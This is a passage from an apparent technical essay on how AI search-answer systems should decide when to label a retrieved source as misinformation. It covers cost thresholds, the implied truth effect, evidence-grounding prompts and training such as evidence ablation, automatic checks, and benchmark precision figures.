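This is a good argument for the retrieved-evidence rule but a weak one for a high threshold. If readers can see the two passages, some will notice a mistaken label, so each false accusation will do less harm. That lowers *A* in the formula, which lowers the threshold. A system that shows its evidence can therefore use the label somewhat more freely than one that gives only a verdict.

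How much more freely the label can be used depends on how many readers check the evidence. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, some participants could reveal a fact check by clicking a button beneath the headline. About half of them opened nearly all 40 fact checks, and the other half opened between seven and eight on average. Checking a cited web page takes more effort than clicking a button. The quotations should therefore appear in the answer itself, and the designer should not assume that a link will protect readers from a mistake.

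Writing out the evidence may also improve the verdict, since a system that has to quote a disproof will sometimes find none. Snopes gives a related reason for its many ratings in *Fact Check Ratings*, warning that a one-word assessment of a complicated matter can even be "misleading". "The 1932 page misdates the opening, according to a newspaper report from 1931" is more informative than "misinformation" and much easier to correct.

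### Taking the missing label as approval

One drawback of cautious labelling is that when a system labels some sources as false, readers may assume it has checked the others and found them sound. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half the participants saw no warnings, and the others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning reduced the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the group that saw warnings rated the unmarked false headlines at 0.229, slightly higher than the group without warnings did. Of the participants asked about unmarked headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

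The effects were larger in a second study, in which 1,568 people decided whether they would share headlines. A red "FALSE" stamp reduced the share who would pass on a false headline from 29.8% to 16.1%, but that share rose to 36.2% for false headlines without the stamp.

Pennycook and colleagues argue that the inference can be rational, and a simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the system labels a share *s* of false claims and never labels a true one. If the claim has no label, the probability that it is true becomes:

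0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − *s*)]

If half of all claims are false and the system never labels a true one, catching 80% of the false claims means that an unlabelled claim has an 83% chance of being true. If the system catches only 10%, the chance is 53%. Readers who know that a system rarely uses the label therefore have little reason to trust a source because it is unlabelled. But most readers of an AI answer don't know how many false claims the system catches, and those who assume it catches most of them will be misled.

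Pennycook and colleagues tried to solve this by marking true headlines as well. When three-quarters of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, people no longer treated unmarked headlines as verified, and were slightly less willing to share them than people who saw no stamps. An AI can adapt this by stating, for every claim it reports, whether the other retrieved documents support it, contradict it, or leave it open.

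The "unresolved" verdict may mislead readers too. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT's verdict was "unsure", while belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when its verdict was "false". If these two changes in belief were the only harms, a "false" verdict would be better than an "unsure" one whenever *p* exceeded 12.75/(12.75 + 9.12), or 0.58.

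This is the best quantitative argument against a threshold of 0.9 or more, but the figures are very imprecise. The second figure rests on only two headlines, and taking the extremes of both 95% confidence intervals gives thresholds from about 0.30 to 0.92. ChatGPT also expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "It is possible that", followed by a statement that it had no information, which could easily sound like mild support. An "unresolved" verdict that quotes two incompatible claims would probably sound less like an endorsement of either.

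Another difference favours a higher threshold. Each headline in the experiment stood alone, whereas a retrieved claim usually has a competing claim. If the system wrongly labels the true claim misinformation, it will normally present the competing claim as the correction, so the reader gets a false answer and a warning against the true one. An "unresolved" verdict at least leaves the reader with both claims.

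Contrary to the earlier assumption, "unresolved" probably does more harm when the claim is false. Suppose the harm is 1.2 for a false claim and 0.3 for a true one, with *A* = 9 and *M* = 3 as before. The system should then use the label when the probability that the claim is false is above 0.88 instead of 0.93, and treat the claim as sound when it is below 0.14 instead of 0.2. The band for "unresolved" moves down but remains wide.

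### False balance

A system that reports both sides of a disagreement can make a settled question look open. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* measured this effect with news articles that gave false balance to the climate debate. People who read them perceived less scientific agreement on climate change than people who did not. The difference was only just significant (*p* = .046), and the study found no significant effect on its other measures, including acceptance of global warming and support for climate policy.

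False balance is a real danger, and it comes from giving two claims equal space while leaving out the strength of the evidence for each. An answer can avoid it without calling the minority claim misinformation, by reporting that several independent measurements support one claim and that the page making the other offers no data. This is neutral about what has been proved, and a reader will not think the two claims are equally supported.

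This reply works only if the retrieved documents include the stronger evidence. If one page is accurate, another confidently makes false claims, and neither contains data, a fair description of the set will make them look equally credible. Lowering the threshold for using the label would not solve this, because nothing in the set shows which page is right.

### When a missed falsehood costs more

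Current systems still miss some falsehoods. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims in circulation. Multiple models repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles about it. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports better results from a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although AI summaries above search results did worse.

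NPR and NewsGuard built their questions from false narratives, so a system that called every story false would have done very well. These tests measure missed falsehoods but not false accusations. A developer who tried only to improve the score would end up setting the threshold for the misinformation label too low.

But in medicine or an emergency, missing a falsehood may be the worse mistake. Suppose a wildfire is approaching, and one page reports that the road north is open while another reports that it is closed. If the system wrongly calls "open" false, the driver takes a longer route, so let *A* = 1. If it repeats "open" and the road is closed, the driver may be trapped, so let *M* = 9. The formula gives a threshold of 0.1, so the system should reject "open" if there is more than a 10% chance that the road is closed.

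For the opposite claim, "closed", the harms are reversed. If the system wrongly calls it false, the driver may be trapped, so *A* = 9, *M* = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. A designer should therefore not give a whole subject such as medicine a low threshold. A low threshold would help the system reject a false claim that a drug is safe, but would also make it more likely to reject a true warning that the drug is dangerous.

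The option of answering "unresolved" also affects the threshold here. If that verdict is enough to make the driver take the other road, its loss might be only 0.2. The system should then call "open" false only if the probability of falsehood is above 0.8, even though a missed falsehood is nine times as bad as a false accusation. If the driver has no time to deal with an uncertain answer and "unresolved" has a loss of 0.9 or more, the band for "unresolved" disappears and the threshold returns to 0.1.

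At that threshold, the system would be acting on a claim that has a 90% chance of being true. Retrieved documents that leave a claim this likely don't show it to be false, so the retrieved-evidence rule would not permit the misinformation label. But the driver needs only the advice to treat the road as closed until the authorities confirm that it is open, and a system can give that advice when the probability that the claim is false is 0.1, without accusing anyone.

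## Getting a model to judge from the documents alone

The simplest way to apply the retrieved-evidence rule is to tell the model to use only the documents. Current models mostly follow this instruction when a document contradicts what they learned in training. They follow it less reliably when the documents don't answer a question but their training data did.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about ordinary people who shared their names with 995 public figures. The models had to record each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, or answer "cannot determine". When a text contradicted the models' prior knowledge of the public figure, for instance by describing the person as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of them ever gave the answer from memory.

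Other texts left out all four facts. One mentioned only that Sheryl Crow enjoys walking and grows vegetables, and GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that she works in entertainment. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the famous names, the age bracket for 14.9% and the country for 6.8%, but never did so for invented names. The other two models never filled in these three facts. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the famous person, so nearly all of them would have passed a check against an encyclopedia.

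When two pages give different years for the bridge and there is no other evidence, the same kind of gap remains. A model that learned 1931 in training can fill it without violating any instruction to read the pages faithfully. Wang and Song did not test documents that disagree, so their percentages may not apply here.

Older models failed even when the text was explicit. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced it with a wrong one. A model that followed the instruction would accept any answer that matched the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Models followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on stable ones. This is somewhat reassuring for updated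 facts, although the models in PAVE often rejected accurate evidence about new events.

### Prompt clauses

Warning a model about a specific likely mistake can work much better than a general ban on outside knowledge. Wang and Song's standard prompt already limited the model to the text, but GPT-5.6 Luna stopped giving unsupported occupations, ages and countries only when they added a warning that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure.

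The warning also made the model too cautious. When the text revealed the person's gender through pronouns, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. A designer who adds such a warning should therefore test it on sets that contain proof as well as on sets that don't.

Pressure to be accurate made the model rely more on memory. When the prompt warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, the share of remembered occupations rose from 17.0% to 25.7%. A promised bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine" raised it to 29.3%. The model may have taken "accurate" to mean true of the world, which is reasonable if the prompt doesn't define it. A prompt for the misinformation label should make clear that "unresolved" is a correct answer when the evidence is missing.

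Asking the model to reason step by step is less dependable. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in accuracy on science questions, in percentage points, when they replaced the correct reference with a wrong one:

| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Stronger instruction to follow the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
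| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |

Reasoning helped when the replacement was plausible and hurt when it was absurd. Most disputed claims in search results are plausible, such as a date off by a year, so reasoning will probably help more often than it hurts. It could still hurt when a true report sounds absurd, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. These results come from one old model, and newer ones may reason more carefully.

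A prompt can also make the model specify the error. Saeed and Razniewski required their checker to assign every refuted claim one of 12 error types, such as a wrong date, a wrong place or the wrong person. A reviewer then knows what to look for in the evidence, though the error type doesn't prove the claim false.

### A quotation for each verdict

If a model has to quote the document, software can check the quotation. Mishra and colleagues had a panel of language models annotate 10,343 retrieved documents. For each relevant document, the panel supplied a quotation of at most 50 words and a one-sentence key fact that followed from the quotation.

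Even with a strict format, only about 82% of the quotations were exact, continuous copies of the text. Roughly another 14% joined separate passages with an ellipsis or matched only in part, and the few that remained didn't match the document at all. Software can compare each quotation with the document and prompt the model to try again if they differ.

The strict prompt also requires every name, date, place and number in a key fact to appear in the snippet. Software can check much of this too. It would catch a model that changed 1932 to 1931 in its notes, unless 1931 appeared elsewhere in the same snippet.

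A misinformation label needs two quotations, one containing the claim and one containing the evidence against it. Even if both quotations are genuine, the label may not be justified, because the second may only state a rival claim without giving evidence for it. A model can also reach its verdict from memory and then find a passage to quote. Mishra and colleagues don't report how much the quotations improved the verdicts.

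### One document at a time

When a model reads all the documents together, it can decide which claim is right before recording what each page says. Mishra and colleagues prevented this during annotation by showing the panel one document at a time. A model that sees only the page with 1932 cannot favour a date from another page, although it could still correct the date from memory.

Three reviewers checked the panel's verdicts on 100 documents, and the majority agreed with 92 of them. The reviewers never changed "supports" to "irrelevant" or the reverse. They could see the panel's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement, but this part of the task seems fairly reliable.

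The comparison can then use the notes instead of the full pages. A designer could also replace the subject's name with a neutral term, so that the model compares two dates for "the bridge" without knowing which bridge it is. In Wang and Song's experiment, replacing names with a placeholder removed all the unsupported occupations, ages and countries. Replacement works less well if other details identify the subject, but the designer should still keep any details needed to tell two bridges apart.

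Writing notes on each document doesn't teach a model to recognize when the evidence is insufficient. Mishra and colleagues tested three models with Chain-of-Note, which prompts a model to write such notes before it answers. The models refused none of 128 questions that the documents could not answer.

### Removing the evidence and asking again

A model that relies on a passage should change its verdict when the passage disappears. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, turned this idea into a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

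1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It answers that they support the claim, refute it or provide not enough information (NEI), and cites the sentences it used.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this until they have removed evidence four times.

All the claims had evidence that supported or refuted them. A grounded model should therefore give the correct verdict at first, then switch to "not enough information" (NEI) when the evidence is removed. In one example, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers removed the sentence that proved it, a small Llama model kept its verdict and cited another sentence that did not prove the claim.

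Let *a*₀ be the model's accuracy at the start and *a*₁ to *a*₄ its accuracy after each removal, all measured against the original correct verdict. High accuracy after a removal is a bad sign, because the model is still giving the right verdict without the evidence it cited. The test has three measures, and higher is better on each:

- **Immediate sensitivity (IS)** is 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, the share of the original accuracy that disappears after one removal.
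- **End-state retention (ER)** is 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀, the share that has disappeared after four. Despite its name, a high score means that the model retained little.
- **Ideal offset (IO)** is 1 minus the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄.

Suppose a model starts at 80% and then scores 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Its IS is 50%, its ER is 87.5% and its IO is 80%.

The table gives IS / ER / IO, rounded to whole percentages. FEVER contains general claims checked against Wikipedia, and the other datasets cover science, climate and COVID-19. The last two rows are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Deng and colleagues trained further.

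| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 / 71 | 63 / 99 / 87 | 75 / 97 / 93 | 66 / 97 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 / 91 | 76 / 98 / 92 | 74 / 97 / 94 | 71 / 96 / 89 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 67 / 95 / 85 | 74 / 100 / 92 | 80 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 / 68 / 63 | 48 / 93 / 76 | 37 / 73 / 71 | 45 / 93 / 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 11 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 15 / 23 | 4 / 8 / 20 | 9 / 18 / 24 |
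| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 99 / 100 / 100 | 92 / 100 / 98 | 96 / 100 / 99 | 93 / 100 / 98 |

On FEVER, the original Llama model kept 56% of its accuracy after the sentences it had cited were removed, and 32% after four such removals. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence.

That conclusion seems too strong for the larger models. A model can have a low IS without using its memory, because other sentences that prove the claim may remain after the first removal. Qwen-2.5-32B lost only 74% of its accuracy on SciFact after one removal but almost all of it after four, as we would expect if it had used the remaining evidence. ER is therefore the better sign of reliance on memory. The three larger models scored at least 95 on it, except for GPT-4o-mini on FEVER.

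IO can also make a weak model look better than it is, because it uses raw accuracy. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 96 on Climate-FEVER partly because it was right on only 52% of the claims to begin with.

### Training with and without the evidence

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, is the training method that Deng and colleagues propose. It uses each claim twice. With all the sentences present, the model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence removed, it learns to answer NEI and cite nothing. The training minimises the sum of two terms:

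−log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(NEI, no evidence | claim, remaining sentences)

Each term falls as the model gives the desired output a higher probability, so the model cannot do well by giving the same verdict in both cases.

The method depends on removing all the evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but they may have missed others that would also settle it. If one of those stayed in the documents, the training would teach the model to ignore good evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models search for more evidence, and also marked the sentences that most of them chose. Without this step, the trained model still scored well on IS, ER and IO, but it became much worse at finding evidence on SciFact and Climate-FEVER.

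Training the model only on FEVER also improved its scores on the other three datasets. On FEVER, IS rose from 43.79 to 99.06. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, improved from 59.95 to 99.04.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which used only claims with their evidence, made Llama more accurate but much less sensitive to the evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before any removal:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
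|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.08 | 82.66 | 69.35 | 83.05 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 90.04 | 84.45 | 87.91 |
| REAL | 95.66 | 89.39 | 74.86 | 88.90 |

The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues excluded claims originally labelled NEI, so the training data for that version apparently never included NEI as a correct answer, and a model trained this way could be expected to stop using the label. Adding ordinary NEI claims might have achieved part of what REAL did.

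REAL lost the most accuracy on Climate-FEVER, where it scored almost ten points below ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from correct verdicts that the ordinarily fine-tuned model reached from memory, which the retrieved-evidence rule would not allow anyway. But Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several articles, so it resembles a set of search snippets more than the other datasets do, and REAL may have made the model too reluctant to combine fragments.

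The researchers also examined the models' internal activity while removing evidence. The original Llama's activity moved towards the pattern it showed when judging claims with no evidence. The REAL version's activity moved less, though on Climate-FEVER the difference was within the margin of error.

None of these experiments included documents that contradict one another, but the method could be adapted. One training example would contain the two bridge pages and a newspaper report from 1931, with "misinformation" as the correct label for the 1932 claim. The paired example would omit the newspaper report, and the correct label would be "unresolved".

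A designer with access to a model's internals could also steer it towards the supplied text. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it prefers supplied text or memory. Pushing the activity along this direction increased the use of supplied information in four model families. Steering of this kind would not by itself help a model choose between two supplied documents.

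### Training a model to write out its judgement

Mishra and colleagues trained models on the whole procedure. They used 943 examples, 81 of them for validation. Each example contains a query, documents and a written trace that follows the stages of the strict prompt and ends with a plan for the answer. It then gives either an answer with citations or a fixed one-sentence refusal for lack of evidence.

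They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on 736 new examples. In 128 of these, the documents did not contain enough information to answer the query, so the model should refuse. The main measure, Refusal F1, runs from 0 to 1. A model scores high only if it refuses most of those 128 queries and few of the others.

| Model | 1,965-word prompt: before → after | 40-word prompt: before → after |
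|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.911 | 0.031 → 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 → 0.905 | 0.015 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 → 0.926 | 0.015 → 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.352 → 0.826 | 0.000 → 0.839 |

Across all the prompts, the untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained models at least 0.826. The long prompt explained exactly when to refuse, so the untrained models' low scores even with it are further evidence that an instruction alone may not be enough. The trained models hardly needed the instruction, and they wrote the trace even when the prompt did not mention it.

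Most of the gain came from training on examples, whether or not they included traces. When Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on the final answers alone, Refusal F1 under the short prompt was 0.796 for Llama and 0.743 for Qwen2.5-7B. Including the traces raised each score by about 0.14, although the models trained with them also had slightly more examples. It also made the output roughly ten times as long.

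The models may have partly learned to recognise the type of example. All 128 refusal queries came from one existing collection, which also supplied refusal examples for training. But the trained models wrongly refused queries from other sources mainly when few documents supported an answer, which suggests that they had also learned something about the evidence.

These results show that training can teach a model when to refuse, but they don't show that it makes misinformation labels correct. None of the 128 refusal examples was a misinformation case, and only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples were. Refusal also differs from an "unresolved" verdict, which still gives the reader both claims. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may need much less training to refuse at the right time.

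### Automatic checks

Training is impossible for many designers, who can only send requests to a company's model. They can still check its output before a reader sees it, and much of this needs only ordinary software:

- **Match the quotations.** Each quotation must appear in the document the record cites.
- **Look for silence.** Saeed and Razniewski's software searched explanations for phrases such as "does not mention". A misinformation label with such an explanation should become "unresolved".
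- **Mask the names.** The system judges the set again with neutral terms in place of names, and investigates if the label changes.
- **Remove the evidence.** The system deletes the quoted evidence and asks again. The misinformation label should disappear.

Wang and Song tested the masking check on their own task, using the answer without names whenever the two answers differed. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 96.5% to 99.9%. The check flagged 12.5% of the model's answers, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and doubled the number of requests.

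The removal check can give a false alarm if another document contains the same proof. The system should then ask the model to cite that document and remove it too, as in Fact-Ablated Evaluation. Misinformation labels should be rare, so it is practical to run these extra requests for each label the model proposes.

Software cannot easily judge whether a stated reason comes from the documents, so a designer may want a second language model to do it. Lee and colleagues' results are a warning that this model can also rely on its own memory instead of the supplied evidence, so it should have to cite the passage behind each reason.

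### A specimen instruction and record

This instruction combines the clauses above. It is a starting point and would need testing on sets with known answers.

> Use the label "misinformation" only if the retrieved documents show that a specific claim is false. Even if you remember which claim is true, do not treat your memory as evidence, because a surprising claim may reflect a recent change. To use the label, complete four fields. For "Claim", copy the disputed words and give the document number. For "Contradicting quotation", copy up to 50 words that conflict with the claim and give the document number. A document that doesn't mention the claim does not contradict it. For "Why the quoted source is stronger", give a reason found in the documents, such as a correction, a primary record or the origin of the error. For "Alternatives ruled out", explain why differences in subject, time or opinion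 do not account for the conflict. If the documents contradict each other on a fact but you cannot complete every field from them, answer "unresolved", which is a correct answer when the evidence is missing.

The two records below are made-up examples. In both, document 1 dates the opening of a bridge to 1931 and document 2 dates it to 1932. Only the valid record's document set includes document 3, a newspaper from 15 June 1931.

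| Field | Valid record | Invalid record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The bridge opened in 1932" (document 2) | "The bridge opened in 1932" (document 2) |
| Contradicting quotation | "The mayor opened the bridge to traffic yesterday" (document 3) | "The bridge opened in 1931" (document 1) |
| Why the quoted source is stronger | Document 3 reported the opening the day after it happened; document 2 gives no source | The bridge is well known to have opened in 1931 |
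| Alternatives ruled out | Same bridge and same event; the year cannot change; no document reports a dispute | Same bridge and same event; the year cannot change; no document reports a dispute |
| Label | Misinformation, for the year only | Should be "unresolved" |

Both quotations in the invalid record are genuine, so the record would pass a check that only matched text. It fails on the third field because neither document says that the year is well known. The model supplied that from memory and used it to choose between two otherwise equal claims. If the system deleted document 1 and the model still called 1932 false, that would confirm that the model was relying on memory. The record would still be invalid even if the bridge did open in 1931.

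## How often the label is right when it is used

Researchers have found few natural examples of misinformation, which makes it difficult to measure what share of a system's misinformation labels are correct. Cattan and colleagues' CONFLICTS benchmark contains 458 queries with their search results, and annotators found misinformation in only five of them (1.1%).

Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most misleading pages out of the top results by demoting them. They also caution that the mix of labels depends on their choice of queries and may not match ordinary search traffic. The natural rate of misinformation could be lower, because they chose queries that tend to produce conflicts, or higher, because annotators find no conflict when every retrieved page repeats the same error.

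Mishra and colleagues' benchmark has 37 misinformation cases in 736 sets, or 5.0%. Of these, 36 are among the 508 sets from live web searches, a rate of 7.1%. That is more than six times the rate in CONFLICTS, although both research groups took queries from the same question collections. The rate varies by collection, from 2 of 137 contested yes-or-no questions to 15 of 85 questions about fast-changing facts.

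Some of the difference may come from the documents, since Mishra and colleagues took most of theirs from the lower half of the search ranking. They also favoured sets with clear conflicts and make no claim about how common each type is in practice.

### Disagreement over the correct labels

Of the 943 training and validation sets of Mishra and colleagues, 20 are misinformation cases according to the released labels and 31 according to the reviewers' first-pass labels. So at least 11 of the sets that reviewers called misinformation have a different released label. A model that matched the released labels perfectly would miss at least a third of the misinformation cases if the reviewers were right about all 31. If the released labels were right instead, a model that copied the reviewers would wrongly report misinformation in at least 11 sets.

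Two reviewers checked each set and chose the same conflict type for 83% of them. At least one reviewer changed the label of 171 sets, nearly one in five. The reviewers could see the existing label before deciding, so they might have disagreed with it more often if it had been hidden. Mishra and colleagues used the review to estimate how reliable the labels are and left the released labels unchanged.

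Agreement on the benchmark was higher, at 95%, but the second reviewer could see everything the first had written, so this figure mostly measures how often the second reviewer accepted the first's work.

### What a handful of cases can show

If a system caught three of the five cases in CONFLICTS, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate would run from 15% to 95%. If it caught about half of the 37 cases, the interval would run from about a third to two-thirds. A sample of 37 would therefore be enough to reject a very poor system but not to choose between two decent ones.

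*BioDivergence* requires at least 100 test examples of a label for its score to count as reliable. Its "direct contradiction" label had seven, so the benchmark marks it as too sparse to score. By this standard, CONFLICTS and the newer benchmark both have too few examples of misinformation to give a reliable score for that label.

Cattan and colleagues group the five misinformation cases with 62 outdated ones when they report how often answers followed the expected behaviour, so the result is almost entirely about outdated information.

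### Eleven decision models and Gemini

In October 2026 Khatri and colleagues tested whether "decision models" can assign the five labels. A decision model returns a probability for each answer in a fixed list instead of writing text, which makes it cheap and fast. The researchers tested every decision model on one commercial service that could accept the task, 11 models from seven companies, and compared them with two Gemini models. They used 52 CONFLICTS queries to choose settings and the other 406 for the test. All the models received the same search results and the original label definitions.

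The table gives the share of all labels that were correct, then the F1 score for misinformation. Like the earlier Refusal F1, this score falls with both missed cases and wrong uses of the label, but it runs from 0 to 100. The last three columns come from a separate test with planted false sources.

| System | Accuracy, all labels (%) | Misinformation F1, four real cases | Planted sources: hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | AUROC |
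|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0 | 25.0 | 52.1 | 3.1 | – |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 66.7 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Baseten Mammoth-1 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 5.2 | 0.81 |
| Baseten Elephant-1 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.78 |
| Liquid d1 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 0.81 |
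| Jev 1.13 | 61.8 | 10.2 | 66.7 | 17.7 | 0.81 |
| Perplexity Decider Flash v1.2 | 61.8 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3 | 9.8 | – | – | – |
| Jev 1.14 | 59.6 | 9.0 | 64.6 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 58.1 | 4.5 | 46.9 | 16.7 | 0.76 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 0.66 |

Most of the decision models did about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a quarter of its cost or less. At its lowest thinking level, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better, and significantly better than eight of the 11. With more thinking, its accuracy fell to 66.7%.

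Overall accuracy barely measures how well a system uses the misinformation label, because a system that never used it would lose at most one point. Seven of the 11 decision models, including the most accurate one, identified none of the four misinformation cases. An average that counts the five labels equally gives those four cases too much weight. On that average, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-6 Luna Decisions by 6.6 points, and five of those points come from the four cases.

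The F1 scores still give a rough estimate of how many labels were wrong. With four real cases, F1 as a fraction is 2*h*/(*n* + 4), where *n* is the number of times the system used the label and *h* is the number of times the label was correct. Jev 1.13's score of 10.2 fits only one combination, 3 correct labels out of 55, so about 95% of its misinformation labels were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fits several combinations, from 1 correct label out of 4 to 4 out of 28, so its precision was between 14% and 25%.

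Khatri and colleagues also tested whether predicted labels improve the final answers. In one language-model judge's ratings, 87.9% of answers followed the expected behaviour without a label, 91.6% did with labels predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 95.3% did with the correct labels. A second judge's ratings showed no gain from the predicted labels. Neither result is strong evidence about misinformation, because it accounts for only four of the 406 queries.

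### Planting a false source

Khatri and colleagues created more cases from 96 sets in which the sources agreed and at least one result contained the correct answer. For each set, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a plausible wrong answer, and software substituted it for the correct one in a single result. The correct label for the altered set was therefore "misinformation". They used the unaltered sets to measure the false-alarm rate.

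Gemini 3.8 Flash used the misinformation label in 50 of the 96 altered sets and in 3 of the unaltered ones. Jev 1.13 used it in 64 altered sets, but also wrongly applied it to a source in 17 unaltered sets. In about a fifth of the altered sets, Gemini reported a conflict but gave it a different label.

Each of these planted errors is a changed name or value in one source. Real errors can be more subtle, such as a true figure with a misleading explanation. The software also replaced only exact matches, so an altered page could give the wrong date in one sentence and the right date, in another format, in the next. Such contradictions would make some planted errors easier to find than real ones.

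The test counts a true label as a hit whether or not the documents prove it, which is a bigger problem for the retrieved-evidence rule. Only one result had to contain the correct answer. If only one did and the researchers altered it, no other document contradicted it, and a model could call it false only from memory. If other results also contained the correct answer, they may have outnumbered the altered one without proving it false. Some of Gemini's 50 hits would therefore break the rule, and a system that followed it strictly might score lower on this test.

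### Why yes/no questions did not help

Accuracy fell significantly for all 11 decision models when Khatri and colleagues split the choice of label into simpler questions. They asked each model five yes/no questions: whether the answers differ, whether all could be correct, whether the topic is contested, whether the answer changed over time, and whether some results are incorrect. Software then combined the five probabilities into a probability for each label.

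The researchers examined Jev 1.13 to find out why. When asked whether all the answers could be correct, it gave an average probability of 0.69 for contested topics, not much below the 0.81 for complementary information. As a result, it labelled 89 of 102 contested queries complementary. When asked about incorrect results, it gave "yes" an average probability above 0.5 for all five conflict types, so it tended to say that results were incorrect whatever the documents contained.

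A second version ignored that question and treated misinformation as whatever the other questions left unexplained. If *d*, *o*, *c* and *t* are the probabilities that the answers differ, that the topic is contested, that the answers are compatible and that the facts changed, the formula is:

P(misinformation) = *d*(1 − *o*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)

This was significantly worse than the direct question for four models and significantly better for none. One likely weakness is that the formula can select misinformation without any evidence that a claim is false, only because the model is unsure about the other explanations. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answers differ and gives each of the three innocent explanations a probability of 0.3. Misinformation then gets 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.31, more than any other label.

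The result is also a reason for caution about the five questions recommended earlier for ruling out other explanations. Those questions require evidence from the documents at each step, and the last can end in "unresolved", whereas the decision models gave only probabilities. These differences may matter a great deal, but a designer should compare the five questions with a single direct question before relying on them.

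### From hit rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of sets with a false source. Let *h* be the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The precision of the misinformation label is:

*bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table applies the rates from the planted test to 10,000 retrieved sets, first at the base rate in CONFLICTS and then at 10%:

| Base rate | System | Correct labels | False alarms | Precision |
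|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 458 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57 | 307 | 16% |
| 5 in 458 | Jev 1.13 | 73 | 1,751 | 4% |
| 10% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 521 | 279 | 65% |
| 10% | Jev 1.13 | 667 | 1,593 | 30% |

At the lower base rate, about five of every six accusations by Gemini would be wrong, even though it wrongly accuses a source in only 3% of sets. This is because sets without a false source outnumber the others by about 90 to 1. Among models with at least one false alarm, precision at this base rate ranges from 3% to 21%.

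If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, the threshold worked out earlier is 0.9, so at least 90% of the labels should be correct. Gemini's rates would meet that standard only if at least 35% of sets contained a false source. At the CONFLICTS base rate and with the same hit rate, Gemini would meet it only if it wrongly accused a source in no more than about one of every 1,600 clean sets.

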